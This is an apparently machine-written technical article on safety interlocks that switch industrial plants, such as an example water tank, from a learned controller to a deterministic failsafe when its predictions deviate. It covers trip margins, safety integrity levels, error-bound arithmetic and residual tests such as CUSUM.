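# Safety interlocks that switch industrial plants from a learned model to a deterministic failsafe when its predictions go wrong

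## Industrial control, shutdown systems and learned models

A model-based safety interlock protects an industrial plant that runs partly under a learned controller, a control program whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than explicit rules written by people. The interlock compares a model's predictions of the plant's behaviour with later instrument measurements. If they differ by more than a set amount, the interlock disconnects the learned controller and either switches to a simple rule-based controller or shuts the plant down. Most of this machinery is older than machine learning. Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots already have automatic shutdown systems, with strict rules about which equipment may depend on which, and a learned controller has to fit in with these systems and their rules.

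### One tank

A control loop is a repeating cycle of measurement and adjustment. In a tank ten metres high, for example, liquid enters through an inlet valve, and a downstream process draws it off at a rate that varies through the day. A sensor measures the level. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the level the operators want, then opens the valve further if the level is too low or closes it a little if it is too high. The level changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

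The operators might want the level between 4 and 8 metres, a normal operating range that it can briefly leave without harm. An overflow would be harmful, so engineers also set a safe operating limit, say 9.5 metres, that the level must never pass. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes ordinary control, which keeps a process within its normal limits, from automatic protection, which keeps it within its safe limits.

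HSE also distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip detects that a measurement has passed a fixed point and brings the equipment to a safe state. On this tank, it might close the inlet valve at 9 metres. An interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard, for example by keeping the valve shut while a maintenance hatch is open. An interlock releases by itself once the condition clears, whereas a trip should hold until a person resets it, unless engineers can justify an automatic reset. In everyday use, "interlock" covers both. A model-based interlock performs both functions, since it blocks the learned controller's commands and can trip the plant.

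### Layers of protection

Process plants follow IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for shutdown systems. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) defined a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. On a typical plant, ordinary control acts first. If it fails, an alarm sounds and an operator responds. If the operator fails too, the safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state, using sensors, logic and valves or breakers that are separate from ordinary control. Relief devices act last.

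*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the 2009 final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, describes how to protect petrol tanks from overfilling. The high-level alarm uses the same gauge that operators use for routine filling. A high-high device, or trip, is set above it, has its own level sensor and should ideally stop the filling automatically. Engineers must base the spacing between the two levels on the worst combination of filling rate and time needed to stop the flow. Suppose the level can rise 20 millimetres a minute and an operator needs 15 minutes to notice the alarm, work out the cause and reach a valve. The alarm must then be at least 300 millimetres below the trip. If a new control program fills the tank at 30 millimetres a minute, the same operator needs 450 millimetres, so the old alarm setting is too high.

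These calculations credit operators with little risk reduction. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and it considers one in a hundred the best achievable rate, even with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore credits a low-integrity safety alarm with cutting risk by a factor of ten at most. The fuel-storage report mentions that operators may also hesitate when a shutdown could lead to criticism later.

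The safety instrumented system removes that hesitation, but it still takes time to act. *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014), an engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a system that must respond within 30 seconds. The designers allot 10 seconds to the sensors and logic and 15 to the valve, which leaves a 5-second margin.

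Relief devices need no logic. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* describes relief valves and bursting discs as self-acting mechanical protection, in which the pressure itself lifts the valve or breaks the disc. These devices can fall short if designers sized them for less than the worst case. They guard against excess pressure, so they do not help when an open tank overflows.

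### Why the shutdown layer stands apart

A trip gives little protection if the fault that creates the danger also disables the trip. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes such a failure in a unit that uses a liquid absorbent to capture petrol vapour that escapes while tankers and ships load fuel. The unit's control system failed and left the absorbent inlet and outlet valves open. The overfill protection, over-temperature protection and emergency shutdown all ran on the same control system, so none of them was available. Liquid flowed through the unit and out of the air stack, creating a risk of fire and explosion.

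IEC therefore requires a shutdown system to be separate enough from ordinary control to preserve its safety functions. The two systems may still exchange operating information, and they may share a sensor or valve if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. In the fuel-storage report, the preferred overfill protection for petrol tanks is physically and electrically separate from the gauge.

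The outputs of a shutdown system usually go to a safe position when power is lost. LANL defines a fail-safe system as one that goes to a safe state and stays there when it loses electricity, air or hydraulic pressure. On the example tank, compressed air would hold the inlet valve open against a spring, which would close the valve if the power or air failed. Level switches often work on the same principle. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* describes a common type that normally operates in "de-energise" mode, so that a loss of current counts as an alarm. A broken wire therefore has the same effect as a full tank. The drawback is an occasional spurious trip, a shutdown when there was no danger.

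LANL acknowledges that fail-safe design has limits. A valve that has rusted open stays open despite the spring meant to close it. Some plants are also dangerous without power. HSE contrasts passive protective actions, such as isolating a plant or cutting its supply, with active ones, such as injecting a chemical to stop a reaction or providing emergency cooling. Active measures depend heavily on working utilities. Where a subsystem does not fail to a safe state, IEC requires backup power and a way to detect power loss.

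Engineers grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only occasionally, each level corresponds to a range of average probabilities of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when it is needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
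| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

If ordinary control and operators together would let the tank overfill once in ten years, a trip that fails on one demand in 200 lengthens the interval to about 2,000 years. That failure probability is within SIL 2. It covers the whole chain from sensor to valve and is calculated by adding the failure probabilities of the parts. In LANL's example, sensors and logic with a failure probability of 0.002 and a valve with 0.005 give a total of 0.007. SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and IEC advises designers to avoid needing it. For an ordinary control system that does not meet the safety standards, designers may claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10, which is below SIL 1. This limit exists partly because the control system may itself start the accident.

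These numbers best describe random hardware failures, in which parts wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from experience. IEC contrasts these with systematic failures, such as mistakes in a specification or a program, whose rates can't be quantified statistically because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The errors of a learned model look much more like systematic failures. The model does not wear out, and it will usually produce the same wrong output whenever it receives the same unfamiliar input.

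### What learned models add

A fixed rule for the tank responds to the level and little else. A learned controller could also use the time of day, the weather, electricity prices and how the downstream process usually behaves, and fill the tank before demand rises. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a design for automating high-risk engineering work, assigns adaptation, prediction and search to learned components but keeps the final decision about safety outside them.

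Many such designs include a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the plant, takes in its measurements and predicts what it will do. *Safe-SDL* (2026), on laboratories that run experiments under AI control, describes a twin that forecasts the result before an action, and software that compares the forecast with the observation afterwards. The twin's documented accuracy helps to determine how much safety margin the laboratory needs. Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), on learned control in data centres, notes that an error in one step compounds over a forecast of many steps. If a model of a tank's level errs by 2 millimetres each minute, always in the same direction, its forecast for an hour ahead is wrong by 120 millimetres.

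Nobody can test a learned controller on every situation it may meet. Ten sensors with 100 distinguishable readings each allow 10²⁰ combinations at a single instant, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years. A simple trip faces as many combinations, but its rule is short enough to reason about. If one sensor reads above 9 metres, the valve closes, whatever the other nine read. Engineers generally cannot check a large neural network this way. Grosvenor and colleagues list the difficulties that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified in 2024: conditions in service may differ from those in the training data, the model's inner workings are opaque, rare inputs may produce unexpected outputs, and there may be no independent source of right answers to test against.

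Sampling gives only limited evidence of safety. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) reports no safety violations in 50 runs of a learned system on a simulated water-treatment plant. It also reports that, at 95 percent confidence, this result is compatible with violations in as many as 5.8 percent of runs. By the same arithmetic, supporting a limit of one violation per thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, and the result would hold only for the conditions that the simulator produces.

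The model's own confidence cannot serve as the check either. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it was not exposed to before, and that its estimate of its own reliability is unreliable in the same conditions as its predictions.

### The four parts of the interlock

Engineers can still check the model against the plant while both are running. They start with a prediction, for instance that the tank's level in ten minutes will be 6.00 metres, and an error bound, written ε, which is the largest prediction error that the safety argument assumes. Here ε might be 50 millimetres. When the ten minutes are up, a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds, compares the prediction with the measurement. If they differ by more than ε, a deterministic response called the failsafe takes over. The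 safety argument depends on ε because engineers can keep the tank away from its limit by a margin that allows for errors up to ε, but they can no longer rely on that margin once the true error is larger.

The monitor can compute only the residual, which is the difference between the forecast and the sensor reading. It cannot directly measure the prediction error, which is the difference between the forecast and the true level. If the sensor is accurate to within 10 millimetres, a residual of 45 millimetres could mean a prediction error anywhere from 35 to 55 millimetres, so the error could be above or below the bound.

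BALLAST contains all four parts, but its learned agent changes network addresses inside the plant to confuse intruders, rather than operating valves. A badly timed change could still delay control messages and disturb the process, so a neural network trained on plant records first forecasts the effect on quantities such as a tank level that should stay between 500 and 800 millimetres. The designers set the error margin at the 99th percentile of the forecast error on data held out of training, so about one in a hundred forecasts on that data had an error larger than this margin. They also added a guard band of 30 millimetres at each end. Together, the two margins limit an acceptable forecast to roughly 542 to 758 millimetres. If the forecast falls outside that range, the software keeps the current addresses for another interval.

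### Two reasons to trip

A limit trip acts because the plant has reached a dangerous state, such as too high a level. A trip on model error can act while the level is still in the middle of its normal range, because it responds to the difference between the measured level and the model's forecast. Suppose the twin forecast 6.0 metres and the sensor reads 6.4. Nothing is about to overflow, but the learned controller has been setting the valve from a forecast that was 400 millimetres out, and there is no longer good reason to trust the next one.

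A trip based on model error can act much sooner than a limit trip. Suppose the model forecasts a steady level of 6 metres, but the inlet valve jams open and the level rises 20 millimetres a minute. The residual, which is the difference between the measured and forecast levels, passes a 50-millimetre bound in two and a half minutes, while the level takes two and a half hours to reach a limit trip at 9 metres. The model-error trip cannot replace the limit trip, because a good model may predict an overflow to the millimetre, in which case the residual is zero and only the limit trip closes the valve.

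A large residual is also ambiguous, because the twin may be out of date, the valve may be sticking, or the sensor may have drifted while the plant is healthy. BALLAST narrows down the cause with a mass balance, which checks whether the change in the tank's volume matches the flow in minus the flow out. If the twin and the sensors agree but the volumes do not balance, the designers suspect false sensor data. If the twin and the sensors diverge by more than 5 percent of the permitted range and the volumes do balance, they suspect the twin. They treat this divergence as a possible attack only if it opens within an hour, and leave a gap that grows over weeks to maintenance. A plain threshold on the residual would trip in all of these cases except the one where the twin has absorbed false data. Some of those trips would be spurious, and IEC requires designers of a safety instrumented system to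 state how many spurious trips they can accept.

### Fallback or shutdown

The failsafe can be either a fallback controller or a shutdown. A fallback controller is a simple, checked controller that keeps the plant running. On the tank, it might open the inlet valve when the level falls below 5 metres and close it when the level rises above 7, which loses whatever the learned controller was saving but keeps liquid flowing to the process downstream. Grosvenor and colleagues trace this arrangement to the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from a high-performance component to a verified fallback as the system nears the edge of its safe range. A shutdown closes the inlet valve and leaves it closed.

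Shutdown is easier to verify than a fallback controller and is the right choice for many tanks, but it can cause harm. The fuel-storage report warns that closing a valve quickly can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline. IEC tells designers to look for states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare. It also recognises that some processes stay safe only under continuous control, so they need a fallback controller or another form of active control. A fallback controller needs working instruments, however. If the residual grew because the level sensor had drifted, a fallback controller that reads the same sensor will fill the tank to the wrong height, and only a separate high-level trip will stop it.

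## How an error bound becomes a safety guarantee, and what happens when it is exceeded

To turn an error bound into a safety guarantee, engineers calculate how far the plant could move toward the limit it must not pass before the failsafe takes effect, assuming that the model errs by the full ε in the dangerous direction. The handover must then happen while the plant is still at least that far from the limit.

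### The latest safe handover

Consider a smaller tank than the one above, with a limit of 5.0 metres. A learned controller sets the inlet valve, and a model predicts the level one step ahead, where a step might be a minute. For any command the controller may give, the predicted rise is at most 0.10 metres per step. With an ε of 0.02 metres per step, the real rise is at most 0.12 metres per step. The valve takes time to close, so the inflow stops four steps after the decision to hand over. In those four steps the level can rise by up to 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 metres, so the latest safe handover is at 5.0 − 0.48 = 4.52 metres. In general, for a limit H, a largest predicted rise r per step and a response of n steps, the latest safe handover is at H − n(r + ε).

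At every step, the interlock adds ε to the level that the model predicts for the end of the step. If the sum is at most 4.52 metres, the failsafe will still have enough room when the step ends, so the interlock allows the learned controller's command. If the sum is higher, the interlock switches to the failsafe immediately, while the level is still at or below 4.52 metres because of the previous check. As long as the error stays within ε, a tank that starts below 4.52 metres never passes 5.0 metres, whatever the learned controller does.

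The levels up to 4.52 metres are the tank's safe set, the states from which some available action can still keep the tank within every limit, given ε. The step-by-step argument is an example of a general method. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for forward-invariant sets, which are sets of states that a system never leaves once inside. If such a set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe from any starting point in it. They assume that a vendor has submitted a finished learned controller for certification, so the controller cannot be changed. Their method treats the controller and plant together as one function from the present state to the next, and a verification tool proves that every state in the set leads to another state in the set. The method found such a set for all 45 of their test systems.

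A proof of this kind applies to the plant that the equations describe. To cover a plant that differs from them, engineers have to state how large the difference may be. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore defines its safe set as the states from which some control policy avoids failure under every disturbance within an assumed range. The guarantee is meant to hold while disturbances stay within that range.

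Fuel depots have long used the same subtraction without any learned model. The 2007 edition of *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* works through a tank that overfills at 19.50 metres and receives 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, including time to close another valve if the first one fails. In that time 40 cubic metres enter and raise the level by 0.08 metres, so the trip is set at 19.42 metres. Another tank in the same guidance has no automatic trip. Its owner allows ten minutes, a cautious figure based on timed emergency exercises, which requires a margin of 0.4 metres. The guidance treats the 0.08 metres as a bare minimum and suggests a further allowance, which serves the same purpose as ε, for surges and for liquid that expands as it warms.

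### A larger error during the response

Suppose a second pump, which the model does not account for, starts upstream, and the level in the 5.0-metre tank rises by 0.15 metres per step. The error is now 0.05 metres per step, well above ε. The monitor detects it and triggers a handover at 4.52 metres, and the valve stops the inflow four steps later. The level ends at 4.52 + 4 × 0.15 = 5.12 metres, which is 12 centimetres over the limit, even though the monitor and the valve both met their specifications.

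The handover level of 4.52 metres assumes that the error never passes ε, even while the valve is closing, but the trip fires because the error has already passed ε. A trip at ε therefore protects the tank only if a second, larger bound holds during the response. If engineers can justify a response bound of 0.05 metres per step, the latest safe handover level drops to 5.0 − 4 × 0.15 = 4.40 metres. A handover at 4.20 metres leaves room for errors of up to 0.10 metres per step with the same valve. The table gives the final level in each case, with a predicted rise of 0.10 metres per step.

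| Real error per step | Handover at 4.52 m | Handover at 4.40 m | Handover at 4.20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.92 m | 4.80 m | 4.60 m |
| 0.02 m | 5.00 m | 4.88 m | 4.68 m |
| 0.05 m | 5.12 m | 5.00 m | 4.80 m |
| 0.10 m | 5.32 m | 5.20 m | 5.00 m |

The margin must also allow for detection delay, because the monitor can compare a prediction with a measurement only at the end of a step. By then, the unexpected inflow has already raised the level by up to 0.15 metres. To guarantee a handover at 4.40 metres or below, the learned controller must not begin a step above 4.25 metres.

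The guarantee also assumes a response time. If the inflow takes five steps to stop instead of four, a handover at 4.52 metres ends at 5.12 metres even though the error never exceeds ε. The margin has to cover the worst-case response time, which can be much longer than the average. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which describes a system that switches between controllers, the safety computation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, though both fit easily into the system's control period of 50 milliseconds. The 2009 edition of *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* applies the same rule to human responses. Engineers should compare the time available, from the alarm to the "point of no return", with the worst-case time needed, including for operators who have never met that alarm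 before.

In the example tank, the point of no return is 4.60 metres when the inflow is at its predicted maximum. Above that level, four more steps of inflow will push the tank past its limit even if the model is perfect. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states the general rule that once no permitted action can bring a system back to safety, switching controllers cannot either.

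The most reliable response bound comes from hardware. If the pumps and pipe cannot raise the level by more than 0.20 metres per step, a handover at 4.20 metres is safe however wrong the model is. But an ordinary level trip at 4.20 metres would then protect against overfilling just as well without the model-error monitor. The monitor is more useful where the physical maximum is unknown, or so high that planning for it would waste most of the tank. It starts the response as soon as the error passes 0.02, so engineers have to justify the bound of 0.05 only for the few steps until the inflow stops, not for months of operation. The bound is plausible when the model goes out of date slowly, but much less so when a pipe bursts or a valve jams, because the error can then jump past both bounds in one step.

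Another approach is to design a failsafe that does not depend on whatever has failed. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, study robots that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. At every step, their controller also plans an escape route that it can follow using only the other instruments, and it rejects any action that would leave no such route. In a simulation where a drone's vision failed during landing, this controller aborted the landing and flew the drone away, whereas a controller that planned no escape route crashed it. In another simulation, the drone had to cross a strip of ground on which it must not land, and a controller that looked for an escape route only after the failure brought it down on the strip.

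Their safety theorem requires the position error to stay within its bound at every step until the fallback starts, so one missed detection voids the guarantee. Once the fallback has started, the position estimate can be arbitrarily bad, because the fallback does not use it. In the tank, the model's error still matters after the fallback starts. Closing the valve needs no model, but the inflow that the model got wrong keeps entering the tank until the valve has closed.

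### What a broken bound leaves open

The guarantee is that the plant stays within its limits if the error is at most ε. It gives no information about what happens when the error is larger, so concluding that the plant will then have an accident is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

In the tank example, the error can exceed its bound without causing harm. If the level is 3 metres when the error jumps to 0.05 metres per step, it reaches only 3.60 metres by the end of the response. If the level instead rises 0.05 metres per step more slowly than predicted, it reaches only 4.72 metres even after a handover at 4.52. A single bad step may also be harmless if the errors in the other steps are small. An error of 0.05 metres in one step and 0.01 in each of the other three adds up to 0.08 metres, the total that the original calculation allowed. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance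 and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* applies this idea in a monitor that limits the number and severity of bad steps within a time window, so that the good steps compensate for them by the end of the window.

When the model's error exceeds its bound, the tank may still be safe, but nobody can tell at that moment. The interlock trips because waiting to find out uses up the margin that the failsafe needs. Some trips will therefore be unnecessary, even when the monitor was right about the error. In one of the simulations by Sinha and colleagues, an aircraft taxied along a runway by camera and braked to a stop when the monitor triggered. In more than 80 percent of the runs that ended in such a stop, the aircraft would have failed without it, and in the rest it would have been fine.

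A guarantee that depends on the error staying within a bound is weaker when that bound is estimated from data. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) points out that an estimated bound supports only a probabilistic guarantee, while a bound known in advance supports a deterministic one.

### Errors over a longer forecast

So far the errors have added up, with four steps at ε giving 4ε. That works for this tank because an error in the level neither grows nor shrinks by itself. If the real level is 2 centimetres above the forecast now and the flows are as predicted, it will still be 2 centimetres above in an hour. In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, the error can grow, because a slightly higher temperature speeds up the reaction, which raises the temperature further. In a tank with an open drain, a higher level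 pushes liquid out faster, so the error shrinks.

A number L, the Lipschitz constant, describes this behaviour. Take two copies of the plant in slightly different states and give both the same command. After one step, the difference between them is at most L times what it was. Now let a model forecast many steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. Its error after a step has two sources: the new error of that step, which is at most ε, and the old error, which the plant's own behaviour has multiplied by at most L. If e(k) is the error after k steps, then

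e(k + 1) ≤ ε + L · e(k).

If e(0) = 0, the errors after one, two and three steps are at most ε, ε(1 + L) and ε(1 + L + L²). After k steps the bound is ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1), or kε when L = 1. For L = 1.1 and ten steps, it is about 16ε. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved an early version of this bound for learned models that predict probabilities, in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives the derivation above.

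| L | After 4 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0ε | 4.5ε | 4.9ε |
| 1 | 4ε | 10ε | 20ε |
| 1.1 | 4.6ε | 15.9ε | 57.3ε |

In the table, raising L from 1 to 1.1 increases the margin only slightly over a four-step response but nearly triples it over twenty steps. A fast failsafe is therefore most useful on plants that amplify errors.

Error in the initial measurement grows in the same way. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) includes a term for it, L^k times the initial error, where k is the number of steps ahead. With L = 1.1, a sensor error of 1 centimetre can add as much as 2.6 centimetres of error to a forecast ten steps ahead.

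These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel. Engineers can also train a model to predict the state many steps ahead directly, so that it does not build predictions on earlier predictions. *Beyond Myopic World Models* tested this on a simulated walking figure. For a step-by-step model trained on forecasts of at most three steps, the average squared error, on a normalised scale, rose from 0.14 at one step to 0.89 at 200. For a direct model trained on forecasts of up to 100 steps, it rose only from 0.27 to 0.32. The direct model was less accurate a few steps ahead, and engineers still have to measure its error for each number of steps, since no formula derives it from ε. A safety margin also needs a bound on the largest error, which an average does not provide.

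### Margins for a plant that keeps running

Nothing corrects the level during the four-step response. While a plant is running normally, its controller can correct errors as they appear, so the margin need not grow without limit. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to plan a series of actions over some horizon, carries out the first, takes new measurements and plans again. The robust form, tube predictive control, surrounds the planned path with a band wide enough to contain every path the real plant could take, given the error bound. The controller keeps the planned path at least the width of this band away from each limit. The handover level of 4.52 metres comes from the simplest case, in which the band widens by ε at each of the four steps.

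In *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019) include two deviations in the band: the error in estimating the plant's present state and the gap between that estimate and the plan. A feedback rule steers the plant back towards the plan, and they compute a set of deviations that the plant cannot leave once it is inside. They shrink the limits on the planned states by the size of this set. They also shrink the limits on the planned commands, because the corrections need part of the valves' or motors' range.

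For a two-wheeled balancing robot, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) gives the width of the band as a recursion, δ(i + 1) = 0.815 δ(i) + δ(1), where δ(1) is the largest deviation after one step. Because each step keeps only 81.5 percent of the previous width before adding δ(1), the width reaches 1.8 times δ(1) after two steps and 4.7 times after ten, but never exceeds 5.4 times. Without feedback, such a robot falls over, so its errors would grow.

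Proving that deviations shrink is harder with a learned model, because the proof requires knowledge of the plant's equations, and a large neural network does not supply them in a usable form. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, add that a network that predicts from recent history carries most of that history unchanged into the next step. By the usual measure, its L is therefore at least 1, so the calculated margin grows with every step. The researchers instead measured the forecast errors at each step and set the margins to cover 99 percent of them.

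In their experiment, learned controllers had to keep eight zones of a simulated apartment building between 19 and 24 °C during a cold January week while spending as little as possible on electricity. For one controller, the margin for forecast error rose from 1.12 °C for a 15-minute forecast to 2.35 °C for a one-hour forecast. This margin applies at both ends of the range, so the planner had only 0.3 °C left to aim for at one hour. Without margins, three controllers accumulated between 15 and 277 degree-hours outside the range. With them, two had no violations and the third had 0.09 degree-hours. Electricity bills rose by 3 to 25 percent, partly because the controllers had previously saved money by letting the temperature leave the range.

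A margin above 2.5 °C would leave no permitted temperature. Xu and colleagues trained 80 versions of a model jointly with its controller, and 76 of them left some room at every step of a one-hour forecast, but only 4 did over two hours. When no room is left, the safety argument is still valid, but the plant cannot operate under it unless engineers improve the model, shorten the forecast or accept a smaller ε.

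On the example tank, each centimetre taken off ε raises the handover level by 4 centimetres but also makes the monitor trip on smaller errors. Sinha and colleagues recommend a bound that at least contains the errors seen in reasonable conditions, and regard any choice beyond that as a trade-off between cautious operation and frequent fallbacks. Simulation alone may suggest too small a margin. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the method kept the system safe in simulation, but the physical version behaved in ways the model did not include, so the designers had to add margin by changing how far ahead the system looked.

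### How far past the limit

On the tank, an error of 0.10 metres per step is much more serious than one of 0.021, but a guarantee that lapses completely at ε does not distinguish between them. After a handover at 4.52 metres, an error of 0.03 metres per step takes the level 4 centimetres over the limit, and an error of 0.05 takes it 12 centimetres over. If the rim is at 5.20 metres, the liquid stays in the tank for errors of up to 0.07. Input-to-state safety makes this relationship between the size of the error and the size of the overshoot precise.

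*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) starts with a function h that is positive inside the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank, h could be 5.0 minus the level. Ordinary safety requires h to stay at or above zero. Input-to-state safety requires only that h stay at or above −γ(d), where d is the largest disturbance and γ is zero when d is zero and increases with d. γ(d) is therefore the furthest the system can go past its limit when the disturbance reaches d.

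A controller that is safe without disturbances does not automatically degrade gradually when one occurs, so engineers have to design for it. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of a quantity x that must not exceed 2 and changes at the rate −x + x²u, where u is the control input. Setting u to zero is safe without a disturbance, because x then always falls. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters through the input while x is at 2, x grows without limit. A different controller, u = −x², is also safe without a disturbance, and under a disturbance of d it keeps x below 2 + d²/4, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1 and 3 for a disturbance of 2.

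They also have some control over how gradual it is. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) shows how to adjust a controller so that a given disturbance moves the boundary outwards less. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that some designs keep the original limit up to a stated disturbance but guarantee nothing beyond it, while others guarantee only an enlarged set. It proposes a class of controllers that can hold the original limit up to the stated disturbance and degrade gradually beyond it. The tank's handover rule works the same way, with no excess up to an error of 2 centimetres and 4 centimetres of excess for each further centimetre of error.

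This only partly answers the all-or-nothing reading. The definition Kolathaya and Ames use holds up to a maximum disturbance. They consider a version without a maximum less interesting, because a large disturbance would permit states far into the unsafe region. An engineer still needs a second bound on the error to know in advance how far the plant could overshoot. Gradual degradation also helps little when the limit is a point of no return, such as the temperature at which a reaction runs away.

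*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues) relates a learned model's prediction error to the size of the overshoot. Suppose a controller keeps the predicted rate at which the level approaches the limit to no more than k times the remaining distance. If the predicted rate is wrong by at most δ, the level can pass the limit by at most δ/k. With k = 0.5 per minute and an error of 0.05 metres per minute, that is 0.10 metres. This rule needs a controller that can keep adjusting the inflow, so it does not apply while a valve is already closing.

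Taylor and colleagues tested the idea on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, in simulation and with the real machine. Neural networks trained over several runs reduced the largest prediction error in the simulation, and the guaranteed worst case moved closer to the original limit. They calculated that worst case from the largest error in the same run, so a later run with a larger error could go further past the limit than they had calculated.

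## Comparing a digital twin with the plant: a water tank and a paper mill

An error bound calculated from past runs may not hold for later ones, so the interlock keeps computing the residual while the plant runs. The residual is the difference between the twin's forecast and the sensor reading. How well this check works depends on how engineers compute the residual and where they set the threshold.

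### From a sensor reading to a residual

A forecast and a reading are comparable only if they refer to the same moment. If a tank's level is rising 20 millimetres a minute and the twin's clock is 30 seconds out, even a perfect twin will show a residual of 10 millimetres. *Mixed-Reality Feedback Control* (Soydan and Gleirscher, 2026) combines signals from a physical plant and a simulated one, and requires their clocks to agree within a stated bound. It uses the Precision Time Protocol, in which computers exchange time-stamped messages, estimate the messages' travel time and correct their clocks. A good implementation is accurate to less than a microsecond.

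Even with synchronised clocks, the twin and the sensor may produce their values at different moments. Soydan and Gleirscher therefore convert both series to a common time grid by drawing a straight line between neighbouring samples. If the sensor reads 6.000 metres at noon and 6.010 metres ten seconds later, the estimate for four seconds past noon is 6.004 metres. The software can't calculate this estimate until the later reading arrives, six seconds after the time being estimated. Units and variable names must match too (*Digital Twin AI*, 2026). All this work, the control calculation and any communication delay must fit within one control cycle.

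The twin also needs regular corrections from the sensors, or its forecasts will drift from the plant's actual state. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft's twin, which extrapolates from its own models until the next telemetry arrives. The difference between forecast and telemetry must then stay below a separate threshold for each subsystem.

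The software must subtract the twin's forecast from the sensor reading before it corrects the twin. Suppose the twin forecasts 6.000 metres, the sensor reads 6.060, and each correction moves the twin 80 percent of the way to the reading. Subtracting first gives a residual of 60 millimetres, but correcting first leaves only 12. *Darpan* (2026), a twin of a distributed computing system, avoids this mistake by letting a new observation change only later predictions, never those already issued.

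The comparison can also use quantities computed from raw readings. In *TiLA*, Park, Easwaran and Andalam (2020) compared a twin of an assembly line with data from a simulated line. An unbalanced conveyor motor showed up as extra power at 30, 60 and 90 hertz, and a failing robot joint as a torque that gradually departed from the twin's.

Many monitors also filter the residuals before testing them. Averaging the last nine residuals cuts independent random noise to a third, but it slows the response. If the residual jumps from zero to 60 millimetres and stays there, the average takes five samples to pass 30 millimetres.

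### Three ways to test a residual

The simplest test trips when the residual passes a fixed threshold in either direction. Suppose sensor noise and small model errors give residuals with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, and the threshold is 30 millimetres. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, they pass the threshold by chance about once in 370 samples. The average number of samples before a false alarm is called the average run length. The false-alarm rate is its inverse, as *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains, so engineers can choose an acceptable rate and calculate the threshold from it.

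A 30-millimetre threshold is slow to catch a twin that is always wrong by 10 millimetres. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, catches it sooner by keeping a running total. At each sample it adds the residual, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets the total to zero if it is negative. A second total does the same for errors in the opposite direction. With an allowance of 5 millimetres, ordinary noise keeps sending the total back towards zero, but a constant error of 10 millimetres adds an average of 5 per sample, so the total passes a threshold of 48 millimetres after about ten samples. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best allowance is half the size of the error that engineers most want to catch. For a given false-alarm rate, it gives the shortest average delay for errors of that size.

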